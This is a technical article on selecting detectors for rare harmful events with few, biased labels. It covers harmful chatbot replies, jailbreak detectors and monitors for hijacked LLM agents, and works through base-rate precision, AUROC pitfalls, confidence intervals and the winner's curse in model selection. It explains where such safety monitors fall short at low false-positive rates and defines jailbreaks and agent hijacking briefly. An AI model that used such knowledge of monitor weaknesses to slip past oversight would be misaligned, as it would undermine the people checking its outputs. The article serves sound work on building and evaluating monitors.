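# Choosing detectors for rare harmful events with few and biased labels

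## What does it mean to select a rare-event detector, and where do its labels come from?

Rare-event detection is the task of finding the few items of an uncommon and harmful kind in a large stream of ordinary ones, such as a faulty part on a production line, an intrusion in a network log, or a harmful reply from a chatbot. Engineers call these rare items anomalies, and a program that looks for them a detector. Different detectors disagree, so somebody has to choose between them. Selection means running the candidates on labelled items, whose true kind people have already established, and keeping the candidate that does best.

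Suppose a company runs a chatbot built on a large language model and wants to catch its harmful replies. The chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies a day, and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, which is the share of all items that are anomalies (here, harmful replies), is 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

Those numbers are invented, but their order of magnitude is realistic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Both sources count what users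 write, and harmful answers are presumably rarer still.

### From a score to a flag

A detector gives each output *x* a score *s(x)*, higher when the output looks more suspicious. The company flags every output with *s(x)* > τ, where τ is a threshold it sets. To set τ, the company usually decides what share α of harmless outputs it can tolerate flagging, scores a large set of harmless outputs, and puts τ at the (1 − α) quantile of their scores, so that only a share α of them score higher. With α = 0.001 and 20,000 harmless outputs, τ falls between the twentieth and twenty-first highest scores.

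One could also set the threshold τ to catch, say, 90% of the known harmful outputs. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) advises against this because there are too few anomalies to set the threshold reliably, whereas harmless examples are plentiful.

Two rates describe what a detector does at its threshold. Recall is the share of anomalies that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal items that it flags. Let the company's detector have a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.001, which sounds excellent. A day's traffic then looks like this:

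| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| All outputs | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are anomalies. Here it is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. More than nine flags in ten fall on harmless text. In general, with base rate π, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

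precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

The formula also shows that the company would gain more precision by reducing false positives than by improving recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate, to 0.0001, would raise it to 47%. Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. A small team can read 1,090 outputs a day, but if every flag blocks a reply, about a thousand users a day lose a harmless answer.

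Stefan Axelsson made this argument for network intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that there is still no clear understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. Test sets hide the problem because the people who build them include plenty of anomalies. On a test set where half the events are harmful, the company's detector would have a precision of 99.9%.

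Language-model agents are programs that carry out tasks by calling tools, and an attacker can divert them with planted text. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for these agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, and no evaluation varied that share. They then computed the precision of their own detector at lower attack rates. With 2% of sessions under attack, precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, it was 0.004. Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were used. At the 2% rate, it was 0.117 against ordinary sessions and 0.039 against sessions chosen to look suspicious.

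More evaluations should correct precision for the base rate, which takes only simple arithmetic. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, uses balanced test sets but recomputes precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It calculates these values cautiously, using the lower confidence limit of recall and the upper confidence limit of the false positive rate.

### AUROC, and why it can pick the wrong detector

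Detectors are awkward to compare by recall and false positive rate because both change with the threshold. A popular alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes AUROC in its own case as the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. In general, AUROC is the share of all pairs of one anomaly and one normal item in which the anomaly scores higher, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for chance-level ranking and 1 for a perfect ranking.

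AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on the base rate, but it averages over thresholds that the company could never use, including those that flag a third of all traffic. Suppose there are two detectors. With detector A, one harmless output in a hundred scores above every harmful output, and the rest score below them all. Its AUROC is 0.99, yet at a false positive rate of 0.001 it flags only harmless outputs. With detector B, half of the harmful outputs score above everything harmless, and the other half score no differently from harmless text. Its AUROC is only 0.75, so a company that selects on AUROC would choose A, even though B catches half of the harmful outputs at the same false positive rate.

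Real detectors swap ranks in much the same way. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four language models and twelve attack families. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards, and each family is a group of attacks that share one underlying idea. On one of the models, Llama-3, a published detector called MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.938 for a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. At a false positive rate of 5%, MTK was still ahead, with a mean recall of 0.742 against 0.683. At 1%, MTK's recall fell to 0.174, while the probe's was 0.416, the highest at that rate for any detector that reads internal activations on any of the four models. The chatbot company has in mind a false positive rate ten times lower still.

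So recall at a fixed low false positive rate is usually the better metric, because it measures the detector at the false positive rate where it will operate. But recall can change sharply with a small change in that rate. For one attack family in the same study, MTK's recall on the Llama-2 model went from 0.114 to 1.000 as the false positive rate moved from 0.054 to 0.076. AUROC uses every pair of harmful and benign items and usually changes less, so it is still somewhat useful as a second metric.

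Developers who deploy such systems limit false positives first. For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers tried many thresholds and kept those with the highest recall on a set of jailbreaks while false positives stayed under preset limits. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared detectors for the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with each threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month's trial. At that rate, the chatbot company would get 500 flags a day. The flag rate is a reasonable approximation of the false positive rate here because, with one harmful output in 10,000, it can exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

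### What a search varies

The company can choose the method, which may be a probe, a separately trained classifier, or a second language model prompted to judge the output. It can also choose the features, such as which of the model's layers a probe reads. Each method has settings, and many have a random seed, which fixes the arbitrary starting point of training. The company also chooses the threshold and, for a language-model judge, the wording of the prompt. Four methods, each with five sets of features, ten settings and five seeds, make 1,000 candidates before counting different thresholds and prompts.

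Published searches range about as widely. Wheat and colleagues compared fourteen methods and tuned the seed like any other setting, allowing fifty seeds for one method alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) varied the probe's design, the seed and the threshold, and tried eight alternative prompts for the language-model judge. The choice of seed can make a detector look better than it is. When Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK with fifty seeds, the seed configured in the public release ranked second by mean AUROC on one language model and first on the other three. They draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers came to use those seeds.

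The company compares candidates and sets thresholds using labelled items called the validation set. The best scorer among 1,000 candidates leads partly because of luck on those items, so its validation score tends to exceed its true performance. This excess is called optimism. The candidate with the best true performance may also have scored lower, and the selection loss is the difference in true performance between that candidate and the chosen one. To measure the chosen detector's performance without optimism, the company needs a test set of labelled items that it hasn't used to make any choices.

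It is easy to break the rule and use the test set for validation. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, averaged the scores of pairs of classifiers and chose each pair's weights by their success on the test set. This probably inflated their best pair's result only slightly, because equal weights did nearly as well, but a search over 1,000 candidates would inflate the best result more.

### Where the harmful examples come from

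Harmless examples are easy to collect because almost any output drawn at random is harmless. At a rate of one harmful output in 10,000, however, the company's reviewers would have to read about half a million random outputs to find fifty harmful ones, so in practice the company looks for them outside random samples.

Labels can come from past incidents, such as outputs that users complained about or that an earlier detector flagged. These incidents are real, but they include only the ones that were noticed. Markov and colleagues selected some of their traffic for labelling at random, some because their current model gave it a high score, and some because the model was unsure about it. Using the model to select examples captured up to 22 times as many undesired ones as random sampling. But the high-scoring examples are, by construction, ones that the current model already partly recognises.

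Red-teamers, people or programs asked to produce harmful behaviour on purpose, can supply far more examples. Cunningham and colleagues had about 7,000 red-team exchanges for evaluation, all from people whose work was not in the training data. However, testers may not try the same things as users. OpenAI similarly notes that error rates on its own test conversations do not represent average traffic, because it picks conversations that are likely to draw a bad response.

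When there are no examples to start from, a language model can write them. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write texts about self-harm because they could hardly find a public dataset. *SYNAPSE-G* (2025) describes a project with so many specific abuse policies that labelled examples were missing or extremely rare. The project used synthetic texts as seeds to search for real ones. Factories also make their own examples of defects by deliberately damaging goods. Wheat and colleagues caution that some natural defects are hard to replicate, and that artificial ones cannot fully replace real data as long as the two differ.

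### Noise and bias

Suppose the company measures a detector's recall on *n* harmful examples from one of these sources. The result can miss the true recall in use for two unrelated reasons:

measured recall − recall in use = (measured recall − recall on the source) + (recall on the source − recall in use).

The first bracket is noise, which arises because *n* is small. If the examples are independent draws from the source, its typical size is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the recall on the source, so a hundred times as many labels make it ten times smaller. The second bracket is bias. It arises because the source differs from what occurs in use, and it does not depend on *n*.

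Biased labels can also make the worse detector look better. Suppose harmful outputs are either blunt or disguised. Blunt ones are easier to notice, so they make up 80% of the labels, though they account for only 40% of the harm in use.

| | Recall on blunt | Recall on disguised | Recall on the labels | Recall in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Detector D | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

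With ten labels, C's measured recall has a standard error of about 0.12, twice the gap between the two detectors, so D will sometimes score higher by chance. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.012 and C scores higher almost every time. Since C is the worse detector, the extra labels from the same source have only made the company more confident in the wrong choice.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this kind of error on harmless prompts. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real users. With only 200 prompts, chance could raise the rate to about 9%, but MTK's actual rates ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models. The rate was lower than with Dolly when they set the threshold on equally small samples of real users' prompts, so the error came from the source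 of the prompts rather than their number. The company can easily avoid this error for harmless outputs by drawing them at random from its own traffic, but finding one harmful output that way means reading about 10,000 outputs.

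## What can ten labelled anomalies say about one detector, or about the best of many?

At that price, the company may well start with only ten labelled harmful outputs. Even if these are a random sample of the harmful outputs that occur in use, so that all error comes from noise, they leave a wide range of possible recalls for a single detector. The recall estimate becomes much less trustworthy once the company uses the same ten labels to pick the best of many detectors.

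### One detector

Fix the detector and its threshold. Each labelled anomaly is now like the toss of a weighted coin: the detector catches it with probability *R*, its true recall. If the tosses are independent, the number *X* of anomalies that it catches out of *n* follows the binomial distribution,

P(*X* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *R*^*k* · (1 − *R*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items out of *n*.

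If the detector catches eight of the ten, its measured recall is 80%. But a detector with a true recall of only 60% would catch eight or more about 17% of the time (12.1% for eight, 4.0% for nine and 0.6% for ten), so eight catches can't rule out a recall of 60%. The exact 95% confidence interval, using the method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, runs from 44% to 97%. Its lower end is the recall at which eight or more catches would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the recall at which eight or fewer would. For ten of ten, the lower end solves *R*^10 = 0.025, which gives 69%, and the upper end is 100%.

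If there are 100 harmful replies a day, a detector that caught eight of ten labelled ones could be missing between 3 and 56 of the 100. More labels narrow the uncertainty about the share it catches, but slowly. The interval is 71% to 87% if it catches 80 of 100, and 77% to 82% if it catches 800 of 1,000.

Many people instead use a textbook shortcut, the measured recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against it for small test sets. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the shortcut only for large samples. If a detector catches eight of ten anomalies, the shortcut gives an interval of 55% to 105%. If it catches all ten, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. A detector with a true recall of 90% catches all ten 35% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval contains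 its true recall only 65% of the time.

The shortcut doesn't improve steadily with more labels either. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 observations it contains the true proportion 95.2% of the time when that proportion is 0.106, but only 91.1% of the time when it is 0.107. For small samples, both papers recommend Wilson's interval, which for eight of ten runs from 49% to 94%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval needlessly wide, which is a fair complaint when comparing chatbots on a quiz. For a claim about safety, though, the extra width seems worth accepting, because the exact interval always contains the true proportion at least as often as its stated confidence level.

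The company also has as many harmless outputs as it likes, but adding 20,000 of them to the test leaves *n* in the formula at ten, because *n* counts only anomalies. The extra outputs do narrow the interval for the false positive rate. If 20 of 20,000 exceed a fixed threshold, that interval runs from 0.06% to 0.15%, and if 200 of 200,000 do, it runs from 0.09% to 0.11%. Harmless outputs also help the company place the threshold accurately, but they don't show which harmful outputs lie above it.

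Using AUROC doesn't solve this problem. With unlimited harmless outputs, the company would know exactly what share of them score below each anomaly, but it would still be averaging only ten shares. If some of the ten anomalies are near-duplicates, it has even less information.

### Two detectors on the same labels

Suppose detector E catches 80 of 100 labelled anomalies and detector F catches 70. Their exact intervals, 71% to 87% and 60% to 79%, overlap, but that does not show that the detectors are indistinguishable. Both were tested on the same anomalies, so those that both catch or both miss cancel out of the difference in recall, and only the disagreements matter. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) makes this point for language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions. If *q* is the share of anomalies on which two detectors disagree and *d*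 is the difference in recall, the standard error of the difference is √((*q* − *d*²)/*n*).

The same two totals can hide quite different amounts of evidence:

| | Only E catches | Only F catches | Standard error of the difference | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F mostly agree | 12 | 2 | 0.036 | 1.3% |
| E and F often disagree | 25 | 15 | 0.062 | 15% |

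The last column comes from McNemar's exact test. If the two detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either, so the test treats the disagreements as fair coin tosses.

Bowyer and colleagues add that pairing reduces the uncertainty in the comparison only when the detectors tend to succeed on the same items. They usually do, because an item hard for one is often hard for the other. The company should therefore keep each detector's result on each item, since it can't use the totals alone to distinguish the two rows.

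Ten labels are too few even for a paired comparison, except in extreme cases. Even if one detector catches every anomaly that the other does, it must also catch at least six that the other misses for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the two detectors were equally good, the probability that all their disagreements would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3.1%, with six disagreements and 6.3% with five.

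### The best of 200

Now the company tries 200 detectors on the ten labels. To isolate the effect of the search, let every one of them have a true recall of 0.6 and succeed or fail independently of the others. One such detector catches all ten anomalies with probability 0.6^10, or 0.00605. The probability that at least one of the 200 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.6^10)^200 = 1 − 0.99395^200 ≈ 1 − 0.297 = 0.703.

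About 70% of such searches find a detector with a perfect score. In the others, the best detector almost always scores nine out of ten. The average best score is therefore 0.97, which overstates the true score by 0.37.

The confidence interval fails as well. For a detector that catches all ten anomalies, it starts at 69%, above the true recall of 60%, so in 70% of these searches the company would report an interval that doesn't contain the true value. The interval is valid for a detector that the company chose before seeing the scores, but not for one it chose because of its score. Choosing the top scorer leads to what statisticians call the winner's curse, an upward bias in the observed performance of whichever candidate comes out best (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*).

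Testing fewer detectors makes a misleading perfect score less likely. The probability that at least one gets a perfect score is 6% with ten detectors, 26% with 50, and 99.8% with the 1,000 candidates that the company could easily generate.

With 100 anomalies, the number that each detector catches has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9. For a bell-shaped distribution, the best of *K* independent draws lies on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is 1.03 for four draws, 2.75 for 200 and 3.24 for 1,000. That puts the best of 200 detectors at about 60 + 2.75 × 4.9 = 73.5 catches. An exact calculation uses

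average best count = Σ [1 − P(*X* < *j*)^*K*], summed over *j* from 1 to *n*,

and gives 73.1, so the expected best score is about 0.73 and the optimism is 0.13. As a rule of thumb, when all candidates are equally good,

optimism ≈ κ · √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*).

This approximation breaks down with ten labels, where it predicts a best score above 1, but it shows that the number of labels matters more than the number of candidates. Increasing the candidates from 200 to 1,000 raises κ by only 18%, which the company could offset with 39% more labels. Cutting the labels from 100 to ten more than triples the noise. Unfortunately, labels are expensive, while the company can add candidates at almost no cost.

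The company may not know how many candidates it has tried. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, describe how people try different ways of preparing their data, such as different treatments of missing values, without realising that this is also a search. If the company cut long replies into pieces in three different ways and kept whichever scored best, it would triple the number of candidates.

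### Optimism and selection loss

When all 200 detectors have a recall of 0.6, the company gets that recall whichever one it deploys, so the selection loss is zero. The optimism is still large, because the chosen detector's estimated recall is much too high.

Now let one of the 200 have a recall of 0.8, and let the company break ties at random. If the good detector catches *k* anomalies, its probability of winning is

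[*F*(*k*)^200 − *F*(*k* − 1)^200] / (200 · *f*(*k*)),

where *f*(*k*) is the probability that a detector with recall 0.6 catches exactly *k*, and *F*(*k*) the probability that it catches at most *k*. On ten labels, this works out as follows:

- The good detector catches all ten with probability 0.8^10 = 0.107. On average 1.2 of the others do too, and it wins 58% of the time. This contributes 0.107 × 0.58 = 0.062.
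- It catches nine with probability 0.268. It can then win only if no other detector scored ten, and it usually has to share first place with several that also scored nine, so it wins just 3.7% of the time. This contributes 0.010.
- With eight catches or fewer, it practically never wins.

The total is 0.072, so the company picks the good detector in about 7% of searches. That is better than the 0.5% chance of picking it at random, but it is a small gain for 200 evaluations. In the other 93% of searches, the chosen detector's recall is 0.2 lower than the good detector's, so the average selection loss is 0.19. With 100 labels, the same calculation gives the good detector a 93% chance of being picked.

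| | Ten labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| **All 200 detectors have recall 0.6** | | |
| Average optimism | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Average selection loss | 0 | 0 |
| **One has recall 0.8, the rest 0.6** | | |
| Probability of choosing the good one | 7% | 93% |
| Average optimism | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Average selection loss | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Real candidates differ by degrees. Hu and Tang model this with two spreads: the standard deviation *s* of the candidates' true performance and the standard deviation *e* of the measurement noise. The scores then have a standard deviation of σ = √(*s*² + *e*²), and the winner's score lies on average κσ above the candidates' mean. Only the fraction *s*²/σ² of that lead is real. The rest is luck, so

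optimism = κ*e*²/σ.

The best candidate available lies on average κ*s* above the mean, and the chosen one truly lies κ*s*²/σ above it. Under the same assumptions, therefore,

selection loss = κ*s*(1 − *s*/σ).

If 200 candidates with a mean recall of 0.6 and *s* = 0.05 are scored on 100 labels, *e* is 0.049. The winner scores about 0.79 but its true recall is about 0.70, so the optimism is 0.09. The best candidate has a true recall of about 0.74, so the selection loss is 0.04.

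Under the formula, selection loss is zero when all candidates are equal, and small when they differ so much that the best one is clear despite the noise. The loss is largest when *s* is about 0.8 times *e*. With ten labels, *e* is about 0.15, so this happens when the candidates' true recalls have a standard deviation of about 0.12. That spread seems quite plausible for a mixed collection of probes, classifiers and prompted judges, although the bell-shaped model is only a rough guide with so few labels.

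Hu and Tang tested their model on language models that rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time. They scored every version on 600 further items, picked a winner using a few of those items, and measured its real lead over the average version on the rest. With 16 selection items, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead on those items, depending on the setting. Their model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064, but overestimated it where a few disastrous rewrites stretched the distribution.

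Researchers who study automatic tuning draw the same distinction under other names. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call the gap between validation and true performance "meta-overfitting", and the chosen candidate's shortfall from the best one tried "test regret". The gap concerns them less, because a search uses validation scores mainly to rank candidates. That is right for someone who only has to choose a detector, but a company that also tells its users or a regulator what share of harmful replies it catches needs an accurate estimate of that share.

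### Similar candidates, and searches that learn

The 70% figure assumed 200 independent detectors, but real detectors resemble each other. Five probes that differ only in their random seed, for example, will often catch the same anomalies. If the 200 detectors fell into 20 groups of ten, with identical decisions within each group, they would count as only 20 independent detectors, and the probability that at least one gets a perfect score would fall from 70% to 11%.

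The resemblance is usually partial. Some anomalies are easy for every detector, and a sample that happens to contain many of them raises all the scores. This shared luck makes the winner's score less reliable, but only luck that differs between candidates can move one ahead of another. If half the variance of the noise is shared, the optimism for 200 equal detectors on 100 labels drops from 0.13 to about 0.09. Hu and Tang found that between 40% and 56% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was common to all the rewrites in its round.

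*Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured how the effect grows with the number of candidates in real searches on 58 classification datasets. For each number of candidates, it compared the best test score with the test score of the candidate that the validation data would have picked. The gap was 0.11 percentage points of accuracy with two candidates, 0.13 with ten and 0.27 with 80. According to the paper, its earlier theoretical bound was too high partly because all candidates are scored on the same test items, so their shared error cancels. The gaps would be larger with ten anomalies than in these ordinary classification tasks.

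A search that learns from earlier scores has the opposite effect. Unlike random search, which ignores those scores, an adaptive search proposes variations on candidates that scored well, including any that did so by luck. Lucky gains can therefore accumulate over the search.

A toy example shows how much faster this can go. Start with a detector that catches six of the ten labelled anomalies. Let each small change to it affect one of the ten at random, which the changed detector then catches with probability 0.6, and let its true recall stay at 0.6 throughout. The search rejects any change that lowers the score. When *m* anomalies are still missing, a change gains one with probability 0.6*m*/10, so the search reaches ten of ten after an average of

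(10/0.6) × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 35 changes.

Random search among independent detectors needs about 165 tries (1/0.00605). The adaptive search is almost five times as fast, but the detector it finds is no better.

Hu and Tang ran real searches of this kind, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Small language models from the Qwen family generated four rewrites of their instructions in each round, for up to 20 rounds. The best rewrite replaced the current version if it scored higher on a set of items that was reused throughout. The final score on the reused items exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

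The loss in real performance was less consistent. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into types, the smaller model gained 24.2 points on fresh items when it used 256 items for selection, but only 13.7 when it used 16. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the size of the selection set made no clear difference. GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, overstated its improvement by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, when it had 16 validation items and a long run. Yet larger validation sets didn't give it measurably better prompts. One reason may be that scoring a prompt on a small set takes fewer evaluations, so GEPA could try many more prompts within the same budget.

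None of these tasks involves rare events, but a company that lets a language model rewrite its harm detector's prompt is running much the same loop. Hu and Tang's results suggest that the company should distrust the final score by default, but that the prompt itself may or may not be worse than it could have been.

Schneider and colleagues summarise a study of 64 datasets in which Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next settings to try, produced more optimism than random search but still found slightly better models. They also cite an older study of 17 datasets that found no significant link between the number of trials and the optimism. An adaptive search responds both to real differences between candidates and to chance differences in their scores. Which has more influence depends on how noisy the scores are, and scores based on ten labels are very noisy.

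### Cawley and Talbot on overfitting the choice

Andrew Ng's 1997 paper *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data* argued that the candidate with the lowest validation error is sometimes not the one to pick, and it already referred to "folklore" on the subject. The standard reference is Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), which showed that tuning a model's settings can overfit in the same way as training the model itself.

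Their clearest experiment used artificial data, for which they could compute the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each one, step by step, to minimise its cross-validation error, which is measured by repeatedly training a model on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. On average, the cross-validation error fell at every step, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

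They then compared two versions of the classifier on thirteen benchmark datasets. The simple version had one scale for all the input features, while the flexible version had a separate scale for each. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it would have done at least as well. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible version scored better on the selection criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). This selection loss, on real data, came from giving the search twelve more settings to adjust.

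Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias from tuning on all the data before cross-validating. Even with only two settings to tune, the reported error was too low on all thirteen datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. This bias was often as large as the differences between competing algorithms. It is small next to an optimism of 0.37, but the datasets had far more than ten labels.

Their explanation also applies to the choice of metric. They argue that a selection criterion only needs its minimum to fall reliably near the best candidate, so a slightly biased criterion with little noise can select better than an unbiased, noisy one. Recall on ten anomalies is very noisy, moves in steps of ten percentage points and produces many ties. AUROC also uses how high each anomaly ranks, so it may sometimes pick the better detector even when the company cares only about recall at a low false positive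 rate. But it can also fail badly, as it did with detectors A and B.

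## How often does tuning on few labelled anomalies pick a poor detector?

Researchers have measured how often real searches pick a poor candidate, mostly with ordinary classifiers, for which labels are much easier to get.

### Overtuning in ordinary classifiers

At every point in a search, one candidate leads on the validation data, and a new one replaces it by scoring higher. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as the amount by which the current leader is truly worse than the best earlier leader. Suppose the company tries four detectors on ten labelled anomalies:

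| Detector | Anomalies caught | True recall | Takes the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Second | 8 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Third | 7 | 0.80 | No |
| Fourth | 9 | 0.65 | Yes |

Tuning picks the fourth detector, but the second, which led before it, has a true recall 0.05 higher, so the overtuning is 0.05. The third detector has the highest true recall, 0.15 above the fourth's, so the selection loss is 0.15. Overtuning excludes the third detector because it never led.

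To compare searches on different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first candidate. In the example, this relative overtuning is 0.05/(0.70 − 0.60) = 0.5, so the search lost half of what it had gained. They call values above 1 severe, because the final choice is then worse than the first candidate.

In a reanalysis of seven published collections of tuning runs, which recorded each candidate's validation and test performance, about 60% of runs had no overtuning, and about 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. Overtuning was severe in about 10%. FCNet, a collection of neural network results, had almost none, but in two other collections more than half the runs had some overtuning and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

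These percentages cover only runs in which some leader improved on the first candidate's test performance by at least 0.001. Schneider and colleagues left out the other 38.5% or so because relative overtuning is unstable when the improvement is close to zero. But the omitted runs include those in which the first candidate was better than every later leader, so tuning could only do harm. The 10% may therefore understate how often a search ends worse than it began. Severe overtuning can also be trivial in absolute terms. If the best leader is 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the first candidate, and the final leader is 0.3 points less accurate than the best, the relative overtuning is 1.5, but the final leader is only 0.1 points worse than the first candidate.

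To find out what makes overtuning more likely, they looked more closely at one collection, by Nagler and colleagues (2024). It includes 14,400 random searches with 500 candidates each, on ten tasks with two classes. The baseline is a simple linear model called Elastic Net, with 500 labelled items, a fifth of them held out for validation, and accuracy as the metric. In the fitted statistical models, changing one thing at a time has these effects:

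| Change from the baseline | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, where there is any | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled items | × 0.76 | × 0.88 | −0.005 |
| 5,000 labelled items | × 0.53 | × 0.66 | −0.010 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 | −0.007 |
| AUROC as the metric | × 2.06 | × 0.80 | +0.012 |
| CatBoost, a flexible model built from decision trees | × 5.0 | × 14.8 | +0.007 |

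The baseline selection loss is only about one percentage point of accuracy (0.011), and with 5,000 items it is close to zero. Repeated cross-validation helps because it uses each item for validation several times, which makes the scores less noisy. The choice of model affects overtuning most, which fits Cawley and Talbot's finding that a more flexible classifier can perform worse.

Selecting on AUROC instead of accuracy makes overtuning more common but somewhat smaller when it occurs. The selection loss is also larger, although 0.01 of AUROC is not equivalent to 0.01 of accuracy. Log loss, which penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was, raises the odds of overtuning by a quarter but cuts relative overtuning by more than half. None of the searches used recall at a fixed false positive rate, so they don't show whether the company should select on AUROC or on recall.

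The smallest validation set in this collection had 100 items, but the company has only ten anomalies. The table suggests that overtuning and selection loss would both be larger with so few, but it doesn't show how much larger.

### Tuning on the test set

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) examined what happens when researchers break the rule against choosing a model on the test data. They point out that the published code for several well-known image and language models does this. They tested the practice on two image benchmarks, MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, and three language tasks, including MRPC, in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

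For each of eight model designs per benchmark, they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random settings and train a model with each.
3. Score all 30 models on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick one winner by validation score and another by test score, and subtract the first winner's test score from the second's.

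This required training 36,000 models. The gap in the last step can never be negative, because the second winner has the highest test score by definition. Fregonara and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant on every benchmark, but that was almost certain to happen, so its size is more informative.

They compared the average gap with the standard deviation of the validation-picked model's test score across the 30 repeats. The gap was smaller for 20 of the 24 combinations of design and benchmark in their main results. It was about half the standard deviation on the image benchmarks and reached 1.13 times the standard deviation on MRPC. Tuning all the designs on the test set hardly changed their ranking, and they conclude that this practice is fairly harmless if everyone follows it and reports it openly.

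However, the standard deviation is a lenient benchmark for the gap. Averaging over repeats partly cancels the differences between random splits, but the gap always makes the model look better than it is.

The same model often won on both the validation and test sets, which is better evidence about the quality of the choice. If all 30 models were equally good and independent, this would happen about one time in 30. It happened in 40% of runs on MNIST-1D, 48% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on MRPC. MNIST-1D and MRPC each supplied about 4,000 examples, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between them. One likely reason is that the language models differed less in quality, which made the best one harder to find. They started from pretrained versions, while the image models learned from scratch and could be ruined by a bad setting.

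### Why large benchmarks show little overfitting

Kaggle contests are a harder test of the same worry, because competitors repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public test set. A private test set decides the final ranking. According to the summary by Schneider and colleagues, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied many of these contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues also cite researchers who built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, another image benchmark. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet set, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, but the ranking of the models held.

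Part of the explanation is the size of the test sets. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the highest score among 1,000 equally good and independent classifiers would be only about one point above their true accuracy. With ten test items, the standard error is 9.5 points, 32 times as large.

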